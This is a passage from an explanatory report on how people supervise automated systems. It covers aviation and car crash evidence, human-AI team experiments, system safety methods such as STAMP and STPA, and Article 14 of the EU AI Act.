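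*Learning from what goes well*, a set of slides by the NASA researcher Barshi (2023), reports that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the American pilots' union ALPA, combines this figure with the 80 per cent of accidents that involve human error. Between 2007 and 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. A fifth of those is about 126,000 flights on which pilots intervened, and dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000. ALPA concludes that pilots kept flights safe that many times for every accident to which human error contributed.

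The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because many malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing. If one in 1,000 would have, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error, but if the fraction was one in a million, they prevented fewer than one. Nobody seems to have measured that fraction, and the union has an interest in a high estimate. The 20 per cent figure is still useful evidence of how much work the accident files leave out.

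### American crash reports

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow. The database of these reports could supply part of what individual investigations lack, but NTSB examined it after the two BlueCruise crashes and found large gaps.

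By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. One other manufacturer had filed 99 and another 60. Eight had filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine had filed fewer than 10.

It would be easy to read this as a league table of dangerous cars. But the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = miles driven with the system on × reportable crashes per mile × share of those crashes that the manufacturer learns about and reports

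The number of crash reports a company files depends on how many miles its customers drive with the system on, how often they crash per mile, and what share of those crashes the company learns about. Only the crash rate measures safety. If one company's customers drive ten times as many miles with the system on as another's, and the company learns of 90 per cent of its crashes while the other learns of 10 per cent, it will file 90 times as many reports at the same crash rate. Tesla actually filed about 70 times as many reports as Ford, which filed 35.

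These numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that the last term varies a lot. About 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came from telematics, data that a car sends its manufacturer by radio. Ford had not designed its telematics to find reportable crashes, and the data did not include whether an airbag had gone off. At least 16 of Ford's 35 reports began when the driver or their representative got in touch.

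Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum its staff were monitoring. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it. The Philadelphia car had automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Since Ford did not know about this fatal crash for a month, it has presumably never heard of some less serious ones. The NTSB thinks crashes with Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

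Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla's share falls from about 85 per cent to around 56, based on the board's rounded percentages. Removing them doesn't correct the ranking either, because drivers would have told Tesla about some of those crashes anyway. But the drop shows how much the count depends on how a company learns of crashes, so a company that gets better at finding its crashes will look more dangerous.

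Very low sales of their systems probably do not explain the other manufacturers' low counts. In a study of nine of these manufacturers, 54 per cent of 2023 models were capable of Level 2 driving. That figure does not measure how many miles were driven with the system on, and a system used mostly on motorways faces different hazards from one used in towns. Manufacturers also do not have to report the same kinds of crash when the driver was steering without help, so the database alone cannot show whether Level 2 is safer than ordinary driving.

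Regulators can still use the reports to look for repeated failures, such as cars hitting stationary vehicles at night. A cluster is worth investigating even if nobody knows the rate. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks approval to collect the reports for another three years, with some modifications.

### Accidents that people prevented

Some researchers have tried to document the accidents that people prevented, which accident records leave out. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, examined runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. At Austin, Texas, in February 2023, an arriving crew acted quickly and narrowly averted what could have been a catastrophe. MITRE found that people commonly take such actions for granted and do not notice them. The Austin incident came close enough to disaster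 to attract attention, but if a crew spots the same conflict a minute earlier, there may be nothing to investigate.

The most detailed attempt is the report by Sarter and colleagues, which the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy. They argue that accident statistics give a "highly biased view" of what operators contribute, and analyse 14 accidents that ended better than anyone might have expected.

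United Airlines flight 232 is the strongest of these cases. In 1989 its tail engine broke apart and cut all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and got the aircraft to an airport. It crashed on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Other qualified pilots later tried the same failure in a simulator, and investigators concluded from the results that a safe landing on a runway had not been possible and that no training could have prepared a crew for it. These trials make the case much better evidence than the outcome alone would.

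On Qantas 72 the danger came from the software. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. The computers then pitched the aircraft down, and it lost 650 feet before the pilots recovered. A second, gentler pitch-down followed about two and a half minutes later. The captain noticed the readings on his display fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's. He left the second autopilot off so he could react faster, descended in wide turns in case the aircraft pitched down again, and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

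The crew could not prevent the two pitch-downs or the passenger injuries they caused, but they landed the aircraft safely without knowing why its computers had twice put it into a dive. It is harder to say how much worse the flight would have been without them, because the other two data units were working and the flight cannot be repeated without a crew. Any estimate of what a crew prevented involves this kind of guess, whereas the losses in a crash are certain.

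Sarter and colleagues chose their cases for their good outcomes, which creates the opposite selection bias. They also deliberately left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. On Air Transat flight 236, in 2001, the pilots responded to a fuel imbalance by pumping fuel from the intact side to the leaking side. Both engines ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided for 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores and landed with no deaths. On American Airlines flight 1400, investigators thought the crew had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting a checklist for less important tasks. Either flight could serve as an example of human error or of human skill, depending on which part of it a writer describes.

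Half of the 14 crews also had help from extra pilots who happened to be on board. Qantas flight 32, which lost an engine in 2010, had five pilots in the cockpit, and they still needed about 50 minutes to work through the warnings. So these accidents are good evidence that people can solve problems no designer foresaw, but weaker evidence that a normal crew of two would have solved them.

Five flights that lost power from both engines give the report its closest thing to a fair comparison. Nobody died on three of them, while 16 of 39 people died on the fourth and 43 of 58 on the fifth, where the crew had shut down the engine that was still working. Sarter and colleagues point to calm and good communication on the three successful flights. That explanation is plausible, but the flights also differed in altitude, weather and number of pilots. Hindsight bias may also make a crew's communication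 sound better to someone who knows that everyone lived.

### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

In an experiment, researchers can compare how a person alone, a machine alone and the two together perform the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative number means the combination did worse.

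| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
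| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Creative tasks showed a gain, but it could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results. The difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was still statistically significant.

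The last two rows matter most for supervision. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55 per cent of the time, and the combination 69 per cent. For the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator adds least where the machine is already better at the task, which is often the reason for automating it.

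Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Nearly all the experiments let the person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were too few to show whether that helps.

There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a cockpit or control room. The results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The analysis includes only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, and most involved a series of separate choices rather than hours of watching a system that seldom fails. An average score may also count a trivial error the same as a fatal one. Suppose a machine alone makes 10 small errors that each do 1 unit of harm and 1 disastrous error that does 1,000, for a total of 1,010.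 If adding an operator raises the number of small errors to 50 but prevents the disaster half the time, the expected harm falls to 550, although the combination makes far more errors. Companies usually justify keeping an operator as a way to prevent disasters, which these experiments mostly didn't measure.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The evidence is most consistent on monitoring. In laboratory experiments, several fatal crashes and IIHS field research, people tended to neglect to watch automation that usually worked. These three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Laboratory participants' lives were not at risk, investigators saw only crashes, and the field researchers mostly saw uneventful trips.

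A safe record doesn't show that operators are good at catching automation failures, because the failures themselves may be rare. Airline accidents are extremely rare, yet people in the 1993 complacency experiment missed two-thirds of the failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Both results are possible because the experimenters made failures common. If an automated system fails dangerously once in a million flights and pilots miss two-thirds of the failures, there will be one loss in 1.5 million flights. For the same reason, a bad result in the laboratory doesn't show that the real system is dangerous.

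The fatal crashes cannot show whether Level 2 automation makes driving more dangerous overall. Cicchino's comparison, which found no safety benefit, comes closer to answering that question because it includes cars that did not crash. But a system that prevented some crashes and caused about as many others would produce much the same result as one that had no effect.

The sharpest apparent conflict is between the experiments in which people worsened the results of a better AI and the flights on which people saved the aircraft. The bird and hotel results suggest that the outcome depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. When the hydraulics have failed or the computers are acting on false data, the person is temporarily better, so having one helps. On an ordinary task that the machine does better, the same person's corrections may do more harm than good. The operator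 has to know which situation this is, and the crews of the 737 MAX and Air France 447 found that very hard.

None of this shows whether airliners would be safer without pilots, because no airline carries passengers that way. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with smaller crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one by NASA and the FAA that compared three crew configurations to "quantify the human pilot contribution". Sarter and colleagues review research of this kind, in which crews took longer to start the right checklist after a failure when fewer than two pilots were at the controls. Experimenters can give every crew the same failure and record all the outcomes, including the good ones. But they can test only failures they have thought of, and United 232 suffered one that the aircraft's designers had considered too unlikely to plan for.

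## What system safety researchers recommend

Researchers in system safety start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which states of the whole system could lead to them, and then examine whatever is supposed to keep the system out of those states. Engineers who instead try to list everything that might break will miss the failures nobody has thought of.

### The trouble with "a human in the loop"

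A human in the loop is usually a person who reviews, approves or corrects what software does. System safety researchers object to organisations that appoint such a person and then treat the risk as dealt with, not to the role itself. Kroll and colleagues think that employing people as backups to automation is generally ineffective, for much the same reasons that Bainbridge gave. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

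*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four conditions for controlling a process, whether the controller is a person or a program. Appointing an operator does not by itself meet any of them.

| Condition | What the operator needs | Accident in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A clear constraint to enforce | Knight Capital, whose staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router |
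| Action | A control that affects the process | *John S. McCain*, whose helmsman's wheel no longer moved the rudder |
| Observability | Feedback that shows the state of the process | *Royal Majesty*, whose central display did not show the loss of satellite positions |
| Model | A correct idea of how the process and the automation behave | Asiana 214, whose pilot thought the autothrottle would keep the speed up |

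The Uber operator in Tempe had a view of the road, a brake pedal and an instruction to watch, but she did not notice the pedestrian in time to prevent the crash. Operators need all three, but designers also have to ask whether a person can keep paying attention to the task for hours.

### Leveson's accident model

The best-known version of this approach comes from Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers try to interrupt with stronger parts, backups and barriers. Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Designers set constraints on the system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them adequately.

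In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) builds the model from feedback loops. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and chooses the next command using a process model, its current picture of the process. Control can fail because the controller chooses badly, because the feedback is missing, wrong or late, or because the process model doesn't match reality. In mode confusion, for example, the process is the automation, and the operator's model of it is wrong. Managers and regulators are controllers too. Their commands are budgets, procedures and rules, and their feedback comes from audits and incident reports.

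Control of a system can fail without any part breaking. Engineers define a part's reliability as the probability that it does what its specification requires, while safety means freedom from unacceptable losses. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the difference with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief, normal burst of noise in their sensors. The software registered this noise as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications.

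Human operators were in the loop when a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. They were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

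The operators kept adding heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they regarded alarms and pressure swings as normal during a restart. They had written the work instructions themselves, without the necessary experience or a review by a safety engineer. The control software, which Shell had set up for normal running, gave them little or no help. Above the operators' level, nobody had repeated the tests that once showed the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene, although its composition had changed over the years.

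Leveson emphasises that the protection devices worked as designed. Saying that "nothing failed" is partly a choice of words, since someone could call the missing temperature sensors or the untested catalyst a failure. Distinguishing device failures from other problems is still useful in practice, because more reliable valves would have done nothing about the trapped gas. A weakness of the model is that an analyst can always find some inadequate control after an accident. Accidents therefore can't refute the model, and its value depends on whether it helps engineers find hazards beforehand.

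### A hazard analysis of a partly automated car

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could lead to them.

The example here is an imaginary Level 2 car that steers and holds its speed on fast roads. The danger to analyse comes from a real crash that Dobbe also uses. On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown.

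Step 1 is to identify the losses and hazards. The losses are death or injury to anyone in or near the car, and damage to property. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. One hazard is that the car is too close to an obstacle in its path to stop before hitting it. The designers can control the car's speed and the distance at which it reacts, but not a crossing lorry, so the lorry isn't a hazard in this sense.

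**Step 2: the control structure.** The table runs from the regulator down to the car.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Safety standards, recalls | Crash reports, complaints, investigations |
| Manufacturer | Software, limits on use, the owner's manual | Data from cars, test results, customer reports |
| Driver | Switching the automation on or off, set speed, steering, braking | View of the road, displays, alerts |
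| Automation | Steering, acceleration, braking | Camera, radar, map, the driver's inputs |

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the automation's command to brake gives an example of each:

- The automation does not brake when a vehicle is crossing the car's path.
- It brakes hard for a bridge when there is traffic close behind.
- It brakes for a real obstacle, but too late to stop.
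- It starts braking in time and releases the brakes too soon.

**Step 4: causes.** Suppose the analysts pursue the first of these. The camera may not pick out a pale trailer against a bright sky. The software may not recognise crossing vehicles, because its designers assumed that drivers would use it only on motorways. The driver could still brake, but may not be looking, or may be waiting for the car to act. The manufacturer may not know how many customers use the system on roads with junctions, and the regulator may have no rule about where they can use it. According to the NTSB, Tesla had not designed the system in the Williston crash to identify a crossing lorry, and the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

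**The requirement.** Each cause should lead to a constraint that somebody can build and test. For this one, the constraint could be that where vehicles may cross, the automation must never drive too fast to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects them. If the car needs half a second to start braking and slows at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, its stopping distance at *v* metres per second is

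*v*/2 + *v*²/10.

If a car reliably detects a crossing lorry at 60 metres, its top speed on such roads is about 80 km/h. To drive at 110 km/h, it would need to detect the lorry at about 109 metres. A driver who relies on the car's alert can't make up for the missing distance. Someone who took 4.5 seconds to respond, as the quicker driver did in the earlier motorway example, would travel about 100 metres at 80 km/h before braking.

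The manufacturer could instead prevent the system from working on roads with crossings. Dobbe similarly concludes from the Williston crash that the car should either be able to detect such lorries or be restricted to places where missing them cannot create a hazard. The analysis also leads to a requirement that the manufacturer record the kinds of road on which drivers use the system. Leveson calls this kind of measurement a leading indicator because it can show, before anyone is hurt, that a design assumption is no longer true.

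This example is easier than a real analysis because everyone now knows about the lorry. The four steps make analysts consider software, drivers and managers as well as parts, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which braking matters.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone could foresee enough to prevent every accident. He developed his theory of normal accidents after Three Mile Island. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes what he wrote about that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow thought two properties were dangerous in combination. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little slack or time to intervene. When a system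 has both properties, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied with studies of "high-reliability organisations", their term for organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. These organisations look for signs of failure, are reluctant to accept simple explanations, and let experienced people make decisions in a crisis. They also duplicate important work. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft.

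The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. This was a hard case for Perrow, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident and the armed forces had strong reasons to be careful. Sagan found many near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before take-off.

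Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The bear incident shows a safeguard creating a new danger, as Perrow would expect. But as Leveson and colleagues point out, near misses can be evidence either that the armed forces were lucky or that their defences worked. Deciding between the theories would require knowing how many near misses each predicts, and neither theory is precise enough to predict a number.

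Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both made the mistake of judging whole industries instead of particular designs. Perrow classed aviation as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in a safer category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He admitted that he might have inferred some classifications from the accident rates, which would make the argument circular. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not show that the practices they saw were the reason. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences.

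Leveson and colleagues instead propose reducing coupling by design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This is persuasive, since anyone can check those features without knowing the accident rate. However, they also list TCAS among the devices that help keep aircraft apart. At Überlingen, TCAS and the controller gave one crew opposite instructions, which is the kind of interaction between safeguards that worried Perrow.

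System safety researchers' most useful point for operators is about who should be allowed to act alone. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. This works because the sailor can only stop the landing, which is almost always safe, and so doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. But a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots should still be able to abandon a landing, but somebody has to design the runways and procedures so that doing so doesn't create a second hazard.

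### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better. The original is the Fitts list, from the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control, which listed judgement and improvisation as strengths of people, and speed and repetitive work as strengths of machines. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised the practice in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at").

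System safety researchers argue that lists of what people and machines each do better treat a job as a set of separate tasks that can pass from person to machine without changing the rest. But automating a task creates new work. When a car takes over steering, the driver has to supervise it, and comparing how well people and machines steer doesn't show how poorly people supervise.

Dekker and Woods recommend that designers ask how people and automation can work together. They want automation to be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, so that people can change its course without taking over everything. To make automation observable, a display should draw attention to changes, help the operator anticipate what is coming, and show at a glance when something is wrong. The Air France 447 cockpit did poorly at drawing attention to changes, because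 it displayed no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings.

This criticism seems right, and it is consistent with Onnasch and colleagues' finding that losses when automation failed grew with the degree of automation. The alternative is less complete as a design method, because "make them work together" doesn't settle whether the car or the driver will brake for a lorry. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, still refer to an adapted Fitts list when discussing how to allocate tasks, alongside studies of how operators work. A list may do little harm as a starting point if designers then examine the jobs it leaves to operators.

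### Lessons for AI

Dobbe turns seven of Leveson's lessons into advice for AI developers. Developers should look for hazards in the whole system and how it is used, specify constraints instead of relying on low probabilities of error, and expect systems to drift towards greater risk under pressure to cut costs. They should also change an operator's working conditions before trying to change the operator.

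Dobbe's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, applies the four conditions for control to a public agency. Officials used a system that classified people by risk. The system could act, because it influenced decisions, but it relied on illegitimate information, did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against one. Many families went into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe thinks that an analysis that included the harm to families would have led to a constraint against unjustified accusations, with a proper way to appeal. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer wrongful accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed a way to appeal.

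Dobbe also cites three of Leveson's principles for control shared between people and machines. Operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, be able to act in small steps, and be able to see and reverse their errors before they cause serious harm. The cutout switches on Ethiopian Airlines 302 violated the first principle, because stopping the software also disabled the pilots' easiest way to correct the trim.

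Kroll and colleagues apply the difference between safety and reliability to AI models. A model's scores for accuracy, fairness or resistance to misuse describe only one part of a system. They argue that AI safety researchers often improve such parts and then treat the result as evidence about the whole system. A company also cannot create a safety culture just by adding a procedure. For example, experiments on group decisions have found that appointing someone to argue the other side has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is a formality.

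The arrangement Kroll and colleagues describe most favourably comes from companies that run large internet services. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate in a service, and when a team has used up that allowance, it delays new features. Executives can still overrule this, but they have to account for it afterwards. This way, nobody has to win an argument for caution on the day of a launch. Kroll and colleagues think the arrangement works largely because executives have committed in advance to protecting a long-term reputation for reliability. A company may make that commitment voluntarily when it benefits from avoiding downtime or data loss. Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, they think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

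One objection is that better parts also prevent accidents. In Tempe, software that kept track of Elaine Herzberg's path could have stopped the car even if the operator wasn't watching. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing parts is necessary, so the disagreement is mainly about how much improving a part improves the system. In the earlier model, where the operator checks at the best interval, the total expected damage is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, because the operator checks less often as failures become rarer. Making the software a hundred times more reliable would therefore cut the damage tenfold, which is worthwhile but much less than the hundredfold reduction a developer might expect.

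Kroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether STAMP itself suits AI. An analyst needs to know what each controller is supposed to do, but a model that learned from examples may have no specification of this. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily a company will mistake passing it for being safe.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has adopted part of this advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also explicitly requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must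 appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships largely to their existing safety rules and excludes military systems, so Article 14 would not cover most of the accidents in earlier sections even after those dates.

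Article 14 requires more than a human in the loop. It puts the first duty on the developer, and its requirements cover much of what Dobbe means by action, observability and a correct model. Johnsen and Park still prefer "meaningful human control", meaning that people can actually control the system to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. They consider this idea more useful than oversight because designers must then shape organisations as well as technology to keep people in control of safety-critical work. Article 14 is also a rule about design, so the two approaches are fairly close, but Johnsen and Park's definition also requires that people be able to do the job, which Article 14 does not.

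The clause on automation bias is the weakest part. Awareness comes from training, and Johnsen and Park follow a standard ranking of safety measures that puts procedures and training fourth out of five, after removing the hazard, substituting something safer, and engineering measures such as alarms and displays. Only protective equipment ranks lower. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after they had taken a course on evaluating AI output. Awareness may help a little, but a developer could meet the wording of the clause by adding a warning that doesn't change anyone's decisions.

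Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To apply that standard, a developer would insert known errors, measure how many the overseers catch at a realistic workload, and compare the results with those of the system running alone. Article 14 doesn't spell out such a test, but regulators could ask for one when they interpret "effectively", and the delay gives them time to decide what evidence to accept.

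### Evidence that the recommendations work

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is one of the strongest before-and-after cases, though it is older than STAMP and has little to do with automation. The Navy started it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme applies strict design rules, records and audits to the parts that keep water out of a submarine. In the 48 years before it began, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost none that the programme had certified. Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, as an exception, but the Navy has said that it was not certified.

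SUBSAFE's record is impressive, though submarines also improved in other ways, and many of the early losses involved much more primitive boats. The programme also has a narrow purpose and a customer that can refuse to let a submarine sail. Its record is good evidence that an organisation can enforce a constraint for decades, but it does not show that the same approach would keep a driver from looking at a phone.

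Leveson's main evidence for STPA is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analysed its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through a design and consider deviations such as "no flow" or "too much pressure". The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, found the problem with STPA, using only information from before the fire and reportedly without knowing about the fire.

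The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead on that flaw. A fair comparison would use plants chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong, and would also count the hazards that STPA missed. In 2019, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and an older method, based on the failure of individual parts, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The two methods gave broadly similar results, though STPA found more software problems and the older method found more component failures. Using both may therefore be better than replacing one with the other.

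Leveson, who created STPA, says that scientific comparisons of it with other methods are only beginning in the process industries. She says studies in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard methods, especially once analysts had experience, but she cites none of them for this claim. She wants cost comparisons with HAZOP. The analysis itself probably costs less than meeting the requirements it produces. In the car example, the analysis might take a few weeks, while the resulting requirement would mean better sensors, a lower top speed or fewer roads on which customers could use the system.

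Johnsen and Park cite a systematic review by Dyreborg and colleagues that supports ranking design changes above training. The review covered workplace accidents in general, so it doesn't directly test the supervision of automation. The redesigns in earlier sections also fit the ranking. The new MCAS, for example, protects a pilot who has forgotten the training. But engineers usually make such changes together with new training and procedures, and the accidents they are meant to prevent were already rare, so years without another accident are weak evidence about which change mattered.
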